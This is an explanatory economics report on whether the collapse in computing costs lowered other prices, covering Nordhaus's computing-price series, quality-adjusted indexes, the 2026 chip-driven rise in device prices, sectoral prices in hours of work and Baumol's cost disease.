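# Did falling computing costs lower prices across the economy?

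## What it would mean for cheap computing to lower other prices

Over the twentieth century, computing became trillions of times cheaper and firms in almost every industry came to use it, but prices in general kept rising. The US consumer price index (CPI) tracks the average price of what households buy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), it reached 337.5 in October 2026, which means that a basket that cost $100 on average in 1982–84 now costs about $338.

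Economists puzzled over the effects of computers long before recent advances in artificial intelligence, but AI has made the question more important. Some growth models predict that advanced AI would speed up economic growth within years or decades. Computing is an obvious precedent because it is an input to mental work and its price collapsed. Whether its record is surprising depends on what cheap computing should have done to other prices. The usual word for that effect is "deflation", which can mean at least three different things.

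### Three meanings of deflation

Economists use "deflation" to mean a sustained fall in the price level, the average money price of everything people buy in an economy. Bernanke (2002), in *Deflation*, a speech he gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, emphasized that the fall must be general, so price declines in one sector due to rising productivity there do not count. He traced almost all deflations to a collapse in spending, as in 1930–33, when US prices fell about 10% a year. On his account, technology that makes things cheaper to produce is not the usual cause of deflation.

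A good can also become cheaper relative to other goods. Its relative price can fall even while every price is rising. For example, the computer component of FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) fell from 100 in December 2007 to 34.8 in January 2026, while average consumer prices rose.

A good can also become cheaper in hours of work, which is its price divided by the hourly wage. Suppose a bookkeeper's annual fee goes from $100 to $110 over a decade in which average prices rise 30% and wages rise 50%. The fee has risen 10% in dollars but fallen 15% relative to other prices, and a client now works 27% fewer hours to pay it. The answer to whether computers made bookkeeping cheaper therefore depends on which measure is used.

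The three can differ so much because different forces drive them. The price level depends heavily on central banks, which aim for a little inflation every year. The hours of work needed to buy something depend on productivity. US output per hour in private business outside farming grew 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), so it slightly more than doubled. If wages keep pace with productivity, the average purchase takes about half as much working time as it did in 1987, whatever happens to its price.

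Relative prices cannot all fall at once, because each is measured against the average of all prices. When computers get cheaper, they pull that average down, so everything else becomes slightly more expensive relative to it. The question to ask is therefore whether goods that take a lot of computing to produce became cheaper relative to goods that take little, since the relative price of goods in general cannot fall.

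### Three routes from cheap computing to other prices

Two papers by Bank of Canada economists, *Digitalization and Inflation* (Charbonneau, Evans and colleagues, 2017) and *Digitalization* (Chu, Dahlhaus and Hajzler, 2023), describe how digital technology might affect consumer prices. Leaving aside the computers that households buy, there are three ways it could lower prices: by giving firms a cheaper input, by raising productivity in the industries that use it, and by strengthening competition.

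Computing is an input for a supermarket, which pays for tills, software and data storage much as it pays for electricity. When any of these gets cheaper, the supermarket's costs fall. The size of the fall depends on the input's cost share, which is its fraction of total costs. If $3 of every $100 the supermarket spends goes on computing, computing's cost share is 3%. The amount shoppers save depends on pass-through, the part of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. A shop that saves 10 cents on a carton of milk and cuts the price by 6 cents has a pass-through of 60%.

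The evidence that firms pass on gains from automation as lower prices is limited but fairly encouraging. Chu and colleagues cite a study by Graetz and Michaels of industrial robots in 17 countries, which found that output prices fell in proportion to the productivity gain. In French manufacturing, a 10% increase in automating technology was associated with producer or export prices that were 1% to 2% lower. However, robots are not computers, and the French result may partly reflect which firms choose to automate.

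Besides reducing what firms spend on computing, cheap computing can lower other prices by raising productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a bakery that goes from 100 loaves per hour of work to 110 has raised it by 10%. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If the extra loaves came from a second oven that raised the bakery's combined input per hour by the same 10%, TFP did not change. If they came from better scheduling with the same staff and ovens, TFP rose 10%. When computers are cheap, firms buy more of them, which raises output per hour through extra capital. Software that helps a retailer decide what to restock may raise TFP as well. In 2025 US labour productivity grew 2.2%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.9 points of that to more capital per hour, 0.8 to TFP and 0.4 to changes in the make-up of the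 workforce.

If wages and the cost of capital stay the same, a 1% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) lowers the cost of each unit by roughly 1%. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Prices and ICT Services*, a Federal Reserve paper on information and communications technology (ICT), build this into a model with two sectors, ICT and everything else. If competition is perfect and the sectors differ only in their rate of technical progress, the relative price of ICT falls at a rate equal to the gap in TFP growth between them. The same logic gives a test for industries that buy computers. If computing raised TFP in banking faster than elsewhere, banking should have become cheaper relative to other things.

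Competition affects the other part of a price, the markup over cost. When shoppers can compare dozens of sellers in a few clicks, a shop with a high markup loses customers. Chu and colleagues report a European Central Bank estimate that each percentage-point increase in the share of people who search for goods online lowers inflation in non-energy industrial goods by 0.025 percentage points.

It is harder to tell how much online selling has cut prices. Goolsbee and Klenow found that US online inflation was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower than offline inflation between 2014 and 2017. Cavallo compared more than 24,000 products at 56 large retailers that sell both online and in shops, across ten countries, and found identical prices about 72% of the time. His sample leaves out sellers with no physical shops, such as Amazon, which probably explains much of the difference between the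 two findings. Identical prices also don't show whether the internet affected prices, because they would appear both if it had changed nothing and if it had already forced every shop to match online prices.

A lower markup also reduces prices only once. If a markup drops from 30% to 20%, the price falls by about 8% and then grows at its old rate. Digital technology can also raise markups, because it helps a few very large firms dominate their markets. Chu and colleagues cite an estimate that average US markups rose about 40 percentage points between 1981 and 2014. They still think the evidence points to lower prices on balance, because costs seem to have fallen by more than markups rose. But Charbonneau and colleagues blame the dominance of three telephone companies in Canada for telecommunications prices that fell less there than in other countries.

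### The arithmetic of shares

An average price moves by the sum of its parts, each weighted by its share. So the direct effect of a cheaper input is roughly

cost share × fall in the input's price.

If computing makes up 3% of costs and its price falls 20% in a year, costs fall by 0.03 × 20%, or 0.6%. If firms pass all of that saving on to customers, yearly inflation is 0.6 points lower, for example 2.0% instead of 2.6%. If they pass on 60% of it, inflation is 0.36 points lower.

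Households' own computers carry far less weight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) gives computers, peripherals and smart home assistants a relative importance (share of the whole index) of 0.322% in September 2026. A 20% yearly fall in their price would therefore take about 0.06 percentage points off annual inflation. Shelter makes up 35.2% of the index, so a 0.2% rise in its cost would cancel this. If the memory-chip shortage that Counterpoint Research blames for higher computer prices raised them by 20%, it would add the same 0.06 points.

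The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method in a worked example in *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes* (2026). Energy has a weight of 7.084% and its price rises 6.4% over a year, so it contributes 0.455 percentage points to an overall rise of 2.0%.

Using a wider definition of digital goods does not change the result much. Chu and colleagues put ICT and digital products, including telephone service and video subscriptions, at about 5% of the Canadian consumer basket. The average contribution of these products to inflation since 2018 was about −0.1 percentage points.

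But the CPI weight badly understates how much computing the economy uses. The index covers household purchases and excludes business expenses, according to *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook. A bank's servers are a business expense, so if they get cheaper, the CPI is unaffected until the bank lowers a fee. Even then, the drop is recorded under bank services, with no indication that computing caused it.

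Computing's effect on other prices therefore depends on its share of firms' costs, which is much larger than 0.3%. Byrne and Corrado estimate that the ICT services US industries bought from ICT producers rose from 0.7% of GDP in 1995 to 1.9% in 2014. That excludes the equipment and software that firms own. With the income from those and digital entertainment included, the total averaged 11.3% of what the economy paid its workers over about a decade. An illustrative cost share of 3% is therefore not too high.

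The price fall in the formula is also usually quality-adjusted, which means that a better product at the same price counts as a price fall. If a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with a new $1,000 model that has $100 worth of extra memory, statisticians compare the new price with $1,100 and record a fall of 9%. For US personal computers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring Price Change in the CPI* describes how analysts value the processor, memory, storage, video card and monitor separately, using component prices that they update monthly. The method is sensible, but the buyer still pays $1,000. A buyer who had no use for the extra memory has saved less than the index implies, unless someone still sells the old quality for less.

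### Why a huge price fall need not have a huge effect

Over a year or two, multiplying computing's share of costs by the fall in its price estimates the effect on other prices. Over decades the share itself rises or falls, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. If software can do a clerk's job, a firm buys more software and employs fewer clerks as software gets cheaper, so the elasticity is high. An airline cannot replace a missing pilot with better booking software, so the elasticity between those two inputs is low.

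The standard formula for a firm with a constant elasticity σ shows how much this matters. If computing starts with cost share s and its price falls to a fraction p of its old level, cost per unit of output becomes

[s · p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

times what it was, or p^s when σ equals one. Here is what that gives when computing starts at 3% of costs and becomes a thousand times cheaper, with all other input prices unchanged:

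| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in cost per unit | Computing's cost share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 18.7% | 3% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 96.9% |

The same fall in the price of computing can have a negligible or a very large effect on a firm's costs, depending on the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. If the elasticity is below one, the saving is limited even if computing becomes free, because the firm still has to pay for everything else. If it is above one, computing eventually replaces nearly all the other inputs as its price falls.

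No actual economy looks like the bottom row. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that the industries producing information technology never made up as much as 7% of US nonfarm business output. That rules out the idea that cheap computing was replacing most other costs. It does not settle the elasticity, because people kept inventing new uses for computers, which propped up the share.

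### What each kind of evidence can show

Price indexes most directly show which goods became cheaper relative to others, and by how much, but they don't show why. A fall in the price of televisions could come from better chips, cheaper foreign factories or lower markups. Indexes also miss things that have no price, such as the free map services that have replaced some paper maps. Chu and colleagues note that in such cases the CPI gives only a conservative estimate of the fall in the cost of living.

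Growth accounting splits the growth of output per hour into contributions, each weighted by an income share, much as in the arithmetic above. Given its assumptions, which include competitive markets, it can measure how large computing's contribution was. It is weaker at identifying causes, because TFP is what remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so it mixes technology with economies of scale, reallocation between firms and much else. It is weaker still as a forecast. In 2013, Byrne and colleagues varied one model's parameters between plausible bounds and got long-run labour productivity growth of anywhere from 0.88% to 2.82% a year.

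To get closer to causes, economists compare industries or firms that use a lot of computing with those that use little. If the heavy users' prices fell relative to the others', computing is a reasonable explanation, though heavy users may differ in other ways. The comparison misses any benefit that all industries shared, because subtracting one industry from another removes it. Gains at individual firms also can't simply be added up to find an industry's gain, because a firm may benefit from its computers by taking customers from a rival, without making the industry more productive. Byrne and Corrado report that many studies of individual firms find gains from computing beyond the ordinary return on the investment, while data on industries and whole economies mostly show no such gains, except from broadband.

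Economy-wide inflation is evidence about the overall price level and almost nothing else. If cheap computing permanently lowers prices, Charbonneau and colleagues expect the central bank to loosen policy until inflation returns to target. Inflation could therefore hold steady at 2% whether computing had a large effect on prices or none.

Growth models can compare the actual economy with the one that would have existed under a different elasticity, which data alone cannot do. Their results are only as reliable as the elasticity they assume, and the long fall in the price of computing is one of the few large natural experiments economists could use to estimate it.

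## How far the price of computing fell, and why device prices rose in 2026

Until the Second World War, computing got cheaper slowly, at about the same pace as other work. For six decades from 1945, its inflation-adjusted price fell by between 19% and 52% a year. Nordhaus (2007) established this in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* by collecting prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006.

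### From clerks to microprocessors

A clerk, an adding machine and a laptop do different work, so Nordhaus needed a common unit. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For machines built before about 1944, he mostly used the time they took to add, since almost all commercial machines could only add. For later machines he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory, and for recent ones, benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of programs.

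The early evidence is patchy. In 1909 Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported that its machine cut the time a clerk needed to add a column of figures from nine minutes to a minute and a half. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. Nordhaus warns that estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three, but an error of that size hardly matters when the total change is a factor in the trillions.

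Linking several measures into one series is a bigger risk, because small errors could build up over 150 years. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. In this direct test, the machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The linked series gave a similar figure, 410 billion.

To get from speed to cost, he spread each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. His results for 1850 to 2006 are:

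- Computing power rose about 2 trillion times.
- The cost of a calculation fell about 7 trillion times relative to prices in general.
- The cost of a calculation in hours of work fell about 73 trillion times.

The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. The last two figures differ because wages rose about tenfold relative to prices over the period. Doing arithmetic by hand for a million seconds (278 hours) cost about $458 in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer did the same work for less than a ten-billionth of a dollar.

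Nearly all of this fall came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and Nordhaus estimates that productivity in computing grew about 3% a year. In a statistical test, 1944 fit best as the year growth sped up, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The fall was well under way before 1965, when Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year.

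Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this work to 2022. They divided processor prices by scores on standard industry benchmarks. They covered central processing units (CPUs), the main chips in most computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers designed for video and which now do most of the computing for AI. Both papers use logarithmic rates, which are hard to read when changes are large, so the table converts them to ordinary yearly percentage falls after inflation.

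| Period | What the researchers priced | Average yearly fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Whole computers | 36% | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | Whole computers | 35% | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | Whole computers | 30% | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | Whole computers | 19% | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | Whole computers | 52% | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | Whole computers | 46% | Nordhaus |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 36% | Coyle and Hampton |
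| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 19% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 3% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 28% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 17% | Coyle and Hampton |

The two series can't be joined exactly, because processor prices and computer prices can move differently, but the fall in CPU prices clearly slowed. Until about 2004, engineers could put more transistors on a chip without raising its power use. When they no longer could, clock speeds stalled and chipmakers began putting several processors on each chip. This helps a computer do many tasks at once but speeds up a single task much less.

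The 3% average for 2015–2022 combines very different results, depending on how performance is measured. Computing got about 11% cheaper each year when measured by how many whole-number tasks a machine completes in a given time. It got about 15% more expensive each year when measured by how fast a machine finishes one task of the kind common in scientific work. Coyle and Hampton suggest that chip shortages after 2020 and demand from uses such as AI caused the increase.

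The overall figure also depends on how much computing moved from CPUs to GPUs, which they had no data on. They tried three assumptions and got average falls of 4%, 13% and 17% a year for 2015–2022.

### How a quality-adjusted index works

Last year's computer model is often no longer on sale, so price indexes usually adjust for quality. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different results.

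In the earlier example, a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with a $1,000 model containing $100 worth of extra memory. Suppose the old model scores 100 on a speed test and the new one scores 150, and the shop still has a few of the old model, now marked down to $850.

| Method | What it compares | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker price | $1,000 with $1,000 | 0% |
| Component values | $1,100 with $1,000 | −9% |
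| Same model in both years | $1,000 with $850 | −15% |
| Cost per point of speed | $10.00 with $6.67 | −33% |

Each method relies on a different assumption. Valuing components assumes that buyers value a part at what it costs. Following the same model assumes that shops discount old stock until it is as good a deal as the new model. Cost per point assumes that a laptop that is 50% faster is worth 50% more, which may be true for someone running simulations but not for someone typing letters.

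Statisticians can also estimate the value of each feature from the prices of many models. If laptops with more memory sell for $80 more than otherwise identical ones, the extra memory counts as $80 of quality. Economists call this a hedonic index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used one for desktop computers until 2003, when it switched to component values found online. Nordhaus points out that neither version included a benchmark of actual performance.

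Nordhaus's measure fell by about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002, faster than official indexes of computer prices. Three official indexes fell between 16% and 27% a year after inflation from the early 1990s to 2004. Two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s found falls of about 31% and 32% a year.

Part of the gap arises because a computer contains more than a processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, and its processor accounted for $218 of that. The rest went on the hard drive, disc reader, ports, case, software and assembly. Those parts probably got cheaper more slowly than the processor did, so an index for the whole machine should fall more slowly than the price of a calculation. Neither index is wrong, because they measure different prices.

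Measuring performance directly also doesn't settle how fast the price of computing fell. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 computers over 11 months. Performance per dollar improved 27% a year on one and 46% on the other, and he could not find out why they differed.

He also thinks his long-run figures may be too low, because modern computers can do things that no amount of money could buy in 1900. That is true, but the trillions are still a poor measure of how much buyers gained. Nobody in 1850 wanted trillions of additions, so most of the extra computing went to uses worth far less per calculation than a clerk's sums.

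### Did official indexes miss part of the fall?

Official computer prices fell steeply in the late 1990s. The producer price index tracks what producers receive for their goods. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer prices dip again* (2000), its component for computers fell 22.3% in 1996, 21.6% in 1997, 26.6% in 1998 and 19.7% in 1999. The total drop over the four years was 64%. The Bureau credited better processors and hard drives, as well as strong competition.

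After 2004 official prices fell much more slowly. Byrne and Corrado argue that much of this slowdown was a measurement error. They built new indexes from their own estimates and earlier research, and compared them with the official ones for 2004 to 2014:

| Product | Official yearly fall | Yearly fall in the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| Servers | 10.7% | 26.1% |
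| Data storage | 4.7% | 26.1% |
| Packaged software | 2.5% | 7.0% |

A personal computer of the same quality as one that cost $1,000 in 2004 would have cost about $365 in 2014 by the official figures, and about $67 by theirs.

One of Byrne and Corrado's arguments is based on the price of cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that running a basic internet application cost about $150,000 a month in 2000 and about $1,500 in 2011, a fall of about a third every year. Cloud firms could hardly cut prices that fast for long if their servers were getting only 11% cheaper a year. Byrne and Corrado acknowledge that keeping servers busier would also lower rental prices, but they expect that effect to be temporary.

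For software, the problem was partly which index the government used. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, based its software prices on an index for application software, which had been rising since 2006. Byrne and Corrado estimated indirectly, from other published figures, that prices for systems software, such as operating systems, were falling sharply. They say software prices need much more research.

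I find their case convincing for the decade they studied, with two qualifications.

Byrne and Corrado's own index for personal computers also fell more slowly, by 23.7% a year in 2004–2014 compared with 30.3% in 1994–2004, so part of the slowdown was real. The gap between official and alternative price measures may also have closed since. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU prices fell far faster than the official index for chips and related parts until 2015, but at about the same rate from 2015 to 2022. If Byrne and Corrado are right, computing also added more to productivity growth than official figures imply.

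### Why device prices rose in 2026

In 2026 some of these prices went up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) gives the changes over the 12 months to July:

| Item | Change, July 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computer software and accessories | +21.2% |
| Computers, peripherals and smart home assistants | +3.9% |
| Smartphones | −10.9% |
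| All information technology goods | −4.8% |

Computer prices fell 0.7% in June and then rose 3.5% in July, which accounts for nearly all of the 3.9% rise over the year. They rose another 3.8% in August, 1.4% in September and 0.5% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for a total increase of about 9.5% in four months. The same index had fallen by an average of almost 6% a year since December 2007, so the increases reversed about a year and a half of typical decline.

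EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) sounds more dramatic but describes the same data. Prices rose 5.8% in the three months to October, which would amount to 25% if that pace lasted a year. The Bureau has no official 12-month figure for October because a lapse in government funding stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025.

Software and accessory prices rose 21%, but households spend so little on them that they make up 0.03% of the index. The rise therefore adds less than 0.01 percentage points to inflation. Their prices also fell by about 3% between July and October.

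Smartphone prices rose 1.4% in October, the largest monthly rise in an index that goes back only to about 2019. But the margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so the true change could have been close to zero. Phones cost about the same in October as in July, when they were much cheaper than a year earlier.

Computer prices most likely rose because of competition for chips. Analysts at TD Securities and Morgan Stanley pointed to AI demand for chips and related goods, and Counterpoint Research blames a shortage of memory chips. Data centres and laptops both need memory, and new chip factories take years to build, so when data centres buy more of the supply, laptop makers have to pay more for the rest.

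The official figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Television prices rose 3.3% in October, their largest monthly rise since August 2021, and televisions contain chips too. But audio equipment got cheaper that month. Tariffs may also have raised the prices of imported electronics.

Quality adjustment can make a shortage raise the price index even when shop prices don't change. Suppose memory becomes expensive and a manufacturer replaces a $1,000 laptop with a $1,000 model that has memory worth $60 less. Statisticians compare the new price with $940 and record a rise of 6.4%. For decades the reverse happened, as buyers kept paying about the same and got more for it.

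### Computation and AI models

Laptop prices are a poor guide to the price of computation for AI, and both differ from the price of using an AI model.

The usual measure for AI chips is price-performance, which is how much computing a given sum of money buys. Coyle and Hampton's figures for GPUs, based on the arithmetic operations per second that a dollar buys, show that the cost of computation fell about 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. Their series ends before the 2026 shortage, so it shows the trend in the technology but not the effect of the recent rush for chips. A data centre also has to buy memory, networking equipment and electricity, so its total costs can rise even while processors improve.

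Most firms rent this computing from cloud providers, and the rental price depends on competition as well as on the chips. Coyle and Hampton tracked the price of two popular types of Amazon cloud server in the UK, adjusted for inflation and performance. The adjusted price fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s.

To measure the price of using an AI model, economists need to hold quality fixed, for example by finding the cheapest model each year that reaches a chosen test score. That price depends on how much computation each answer takes, what the computation costs, and the seller's markup. If computation gets 17% cheaper and a better-designed model needs 40% less of it, the cost of an answer falls by half. If a chip shortage instead makes computation 20% more expensive, the cost still falls by 28%. AI can therefore get cheaper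 to use while laptops get more expensive.

Coyle and Hampton note that algorithms had been getting more efficient for a decade, while the computation needed to develop the leading models grew ever faster. So the price at fixed quality can fall quickly without lowering what customers spend. A firm that always uses the newest model may pay more every year, just as someone who always bought the newest laptop kept paying about $1,000.

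## What happened to prices in other sectors

US television prices have fallen 98% since 1997 and college tuition has more than tripled, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed* (2026). Prices for most of what households buy changed by amounts between these two. Typical hourly pay rose 151% from 1997 to 2025, so anything whose price rose by less than that took fewer hours of work to buy. This was true of every category in the table below except childcare and tuition.

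### Prices in dollars and in hours of work

The pay figure is the average hourly wage of production and nonsupervisory workers, who hold about four-fifths of private-sector jobs outside farming. It rose from $12.51 in 1997 to $31.35 in 2025, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Hours and earnings in private nonagricultural industries, 1980–2025* (2026).

| Category | Change in dollar price, 1997–2025 | Change in hours of work needed |
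|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −98% | −99% |
| Computers and accessories | −97% | −99% |
| Clothing | −3% | −61% |
| New cars | +24% | −51% |
| Groceries | +99% | −21% |
| All consumer prices | +101% | −20% |
| Housing | +135% | −6% |
| Restaurant meals | +145% | −2% |
| Medical care | +148% | −1% |
| Childcare | +188% | +15% |
| College tuition | +225% | +30% |

Most of the dollar changes come from compounding the yearly figures in the Economic Report of the President's *Changes in consumer price indexes, 1984–2025* (2026). The rows for televisions, tuition and childcare use *Televisions inflation, 1950–2026*, *College tuition priced at $20,000 in 1977* and *Day care and preschool priced at $20 in 1990*, three web pages that republish Bureau of Labor Statistics series. The computer row joins a Bureau of Labor Statistics series to one available on FRED from 2007. Some rows compare yearly averages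 and others run from December to December, which makes little difference over 28 years. The housing row covers rents, including an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

Clothes that cost $125 in 1997, or ten hours of pay, cost about $121 in 2025, or less than four hours of pay. New cars also took far fewer hours of pay to buy, although their dollar price rose. It went up less than 4% in the 23 years to December 2020, then 18% in the next two years.

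It now takes 21% fewer hours of work to buy groceries than it did in 1997, but almost as many to buy a restaurant meal. Although the ingredients are much the same, a restaurant also sells cooking and serving, which take about as much labour as they did then. Similarly, the price of television sets fell 94% from December 1997 to August 2015, while the price of cable and satellite service rose 80%. Consumer prices overall rose 48%.

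Tuition rose far faster than pay for most of this period, but that stopped about a decade ago. A year of college cost 59% more hours of work in 2016 than in 1997, but only 30% more in 2025 than in 1997. Tuition rose less than prices in general between February 2020 and January 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *College tuition and fees up 4.7 percent since February 2020* (2023). In 2024 and 2025 it rose about 2% a year, while prices in general rose almost 3%.

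Tuition and childcare also carry little weight in the average, though they are a heavy expense for the families who pay them. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave college tuition 1.35% of the consumer price index and day care and preschool 0.70%, together about 2% of what households buy.

Output per hour slightly more than doubled between 1987 and 2025, but an hour's pay for production and nonsupervisory workers bought only 22% more consumer goods and services. Part of the gap comes from how it is measured. Hourly pay leaves out benefits such as health insurance, and consumer prices rose faster than the prices of everything the economy produces. These workers' pay reached $32.53 an hour in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026), but average hourly earnings for all employees rose just 0.1% after inflation in the year to June.

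### Baumol's explanation

The economist William Baumol proposed in 1967 that services such as teaching and nursing become more expensive because other industries get more productive, an effect economists call cost disease. Imagine an economy that produces only lamps and haircuts, where labour is the only cost. Lamp makers double their output per hour, while barbers' output per hour stays the same.

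| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps made per hour | 10 | 20 |
| Haircuts given per hour | 2 | 2 |
| Hourly wage in both trades | $20 | $40 |
| Price of a lamp | $2 | $2 |
| Price of a haircut | $10 | $20 |
| Lamps that cost as much as one haircut | 5 | 10 |

Lamp factories can afford to pay twice as much per hour because their workers now make twice as many lamps in that time. Barbershops have to match that wage or their staff will leave for the factories. Since a barber still gives two haircuts an hour, the shop has to charge twice as much for each. Customers pay because they still want haircuts and their own wages have doubled. They now work three minutes to buy a lamp instead of six, but still work 30 minutes to buy a haircut.

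The mechanism determines relative prices but not the overall price level. If the central bank had kept wages at $20, a lamp would now cost $1 and a haircut $10. The average price would have fallen instead of risen, but a haircut would still cost as much as ten lamps.

Prices for restaurant meals and medical care have behaved much like the price of a haircut, keeping pace with pay. Tuition and childcare prices rose faster than pay, which the simple model can't explain. In that model, prices in a sector with no productivity growth rise exactly as fast as wages. They can rise faster only if the sector's own staff get larger raises than other workers, each hour of work serves fewer people (as when classes get smaller), or other costs and profits grow.

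Baumol also argued that cost disease slows the whole economy. Suppose the economy has 100 workers, split evenly between the two trades, and customers always want five lamps for every haircut. When lamp makers become more productive, the economy needs fewer of them and more barbers:

| Lamps per worker per hour | Workers making lamps | Workers cutting hair | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
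| 20 | 33 | 67 | 133 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 160 |
| 80 | 11 | 89 | 178 |

The first doubling of lamp productivity raises total output by a third, the second by a fifth and the third by a ninth. Total output can never double, however productive the lamp factories become, because even if every worker cut hair, there would be only twice as many haircuts as at the start.

Hartwig (2010), in *‘Baumol’s Diseases’*, derives the general rule. If productivity in the improving sector grows at rate r, and K is the starting ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the improving one, then after t years the economy grows at

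r / (1 + K·e^(rt)).

The economy's growth rate equals productivity growth in the improving sector multiplied by the share of workers still in that sector. If lamp productivity grows 4% a year, the economy grows 2% a year when half the workers make lamps and 0.8% when a fifth of them do. Growth approaches zero as that share shrinks. This result depends on customers buying goods and services in fixed proportions, which Baumol assumed because people do not readily give up necessities such as health care and schooling. Models of AI and growth in which the slowest tasks limit output apply the same reasoning to tasks instead of industries.

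### How much of a productivity gain reaches buyers

If Baumol's account of prices is right, prices should rise more slowly in industries where productivity grows faster. Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested this on 67 US industries from 1948 to 2001. He compared each industry's price growth with its productivity growth over the whole period and within four shorter ones.

In industries whose output statisticians can measure well, the coefficient was −0.965, so if one industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than another's, its price grew 0.965 points a year more slowly. A coefficient of −1 would mean buyers received the whole gain through lower relative prices, and zero would mean they received none. Nordhaus concluded that at least 95% of the gains went to buyers, leaving little for higher profits or wages in the industries that improved.

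He also found that Baumol was wrong to assume fixed proportions. Each extra percentage point of productivity growth in an industry came with roughly 0.7 points more output growth, so people buy more of what gets cheaper.

A weakness of the test is that it uses the same price index to measure both prices and productivity. Statisticians can't observe an industry's output directly, so they divide its revenue by a price index to get output, then divide that by hours worked to get productivity. If the index overstates an industry's price growth by one percentage point, it also understates productivity growth by one point. The industry then appears to have fast-rising prices and slow productivity growth, as Baumol predicted, even if it has neither.

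If firms passed on only half of their gains, and errors in the price indexes varied across industries as much as true productivity growth but were unrelated to it, the test would give −0.75 instead of −0.5. For a true −0.5 to appear as −0.965, the errors would have to vary more than three times as widely as true productivity growth. That is hard to believe for well-measured industries, so the errors probably exaggerate the result but don't fully explain it.

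Nordhaus counted only 28 of the 67 industries as well measured, and most of them are in manufacturing, so his best evidence comes mainly from that sector. The products that became relatively expensive are mostly services, where errors in price indexes are probably larger.

A Swiss study gives a better reason for caution. Hartwig applied Nordhaus's method to up to 42 Swiss industries from 1991 to 2007 and found an average coefficient of about −0.2. The largest estimates came from comparing average growth over the whole period, and were −0.40 for all industries and −0.48 for the well-measured ones. Like Nordhaus, Hartwig used the same price index to measure prices and to calculate productivity, so the shared index isn't enough by itself to push the coefficient close to −1.

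Some of the difference may arise because Hartwig's shorter periods last only three to six years, so booms and recessions affect them more. In a boom, output per worker rises because staff are busier, and firms have little reason to cut prices. Another possible explanation is that many Swiss firms export at world prices, which their own productivity hardly affects. Even so, the two studies together suggest that near-complete pass-through held in the United States over half a century but need not hold everywhere. Since the question here is mostly about American prices, Nordhaus's estimate is the better guide.

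### What the prices imply about productivity

If buyers get nearly all of a productivity gain through lower prices, an industry whose relative price did not fall probably had no unusually large gain in measured productivity, from computing or anything else.

Nordhaus's coefficient can be used to estimate productivity growth from price changes. Tuition rose about 1.7% a year faster than consumer prices in general from 1997 to 2025, which implies that productivity in colleges grew about 1.8 points a year more slowly than average. The same calculation gives a shortfall of about 1.3 points for childcare, 0.8 for medical care and 0.7 for restaurants. These estimates are rough, because Nordhaus studied the prices of what industries add to their materials, while the CPI tracks what shoppers pay. But they clearly point to slower growth than average in all four. Colleges and hospitals bought many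 computers over these years, but their prices show no sign of an unusual productivity gain from them.

Computers may still have helped. The inference concerns an industry's total productivity, so a gain in one area can offset a loss in another. If a college saved 5% of its costs by putting student records online and then spent the same amount on smaller classes, its price would not change. The price would have been higher without the computers, but the price data would not show this. The data also would not show a gain that every industry shared.

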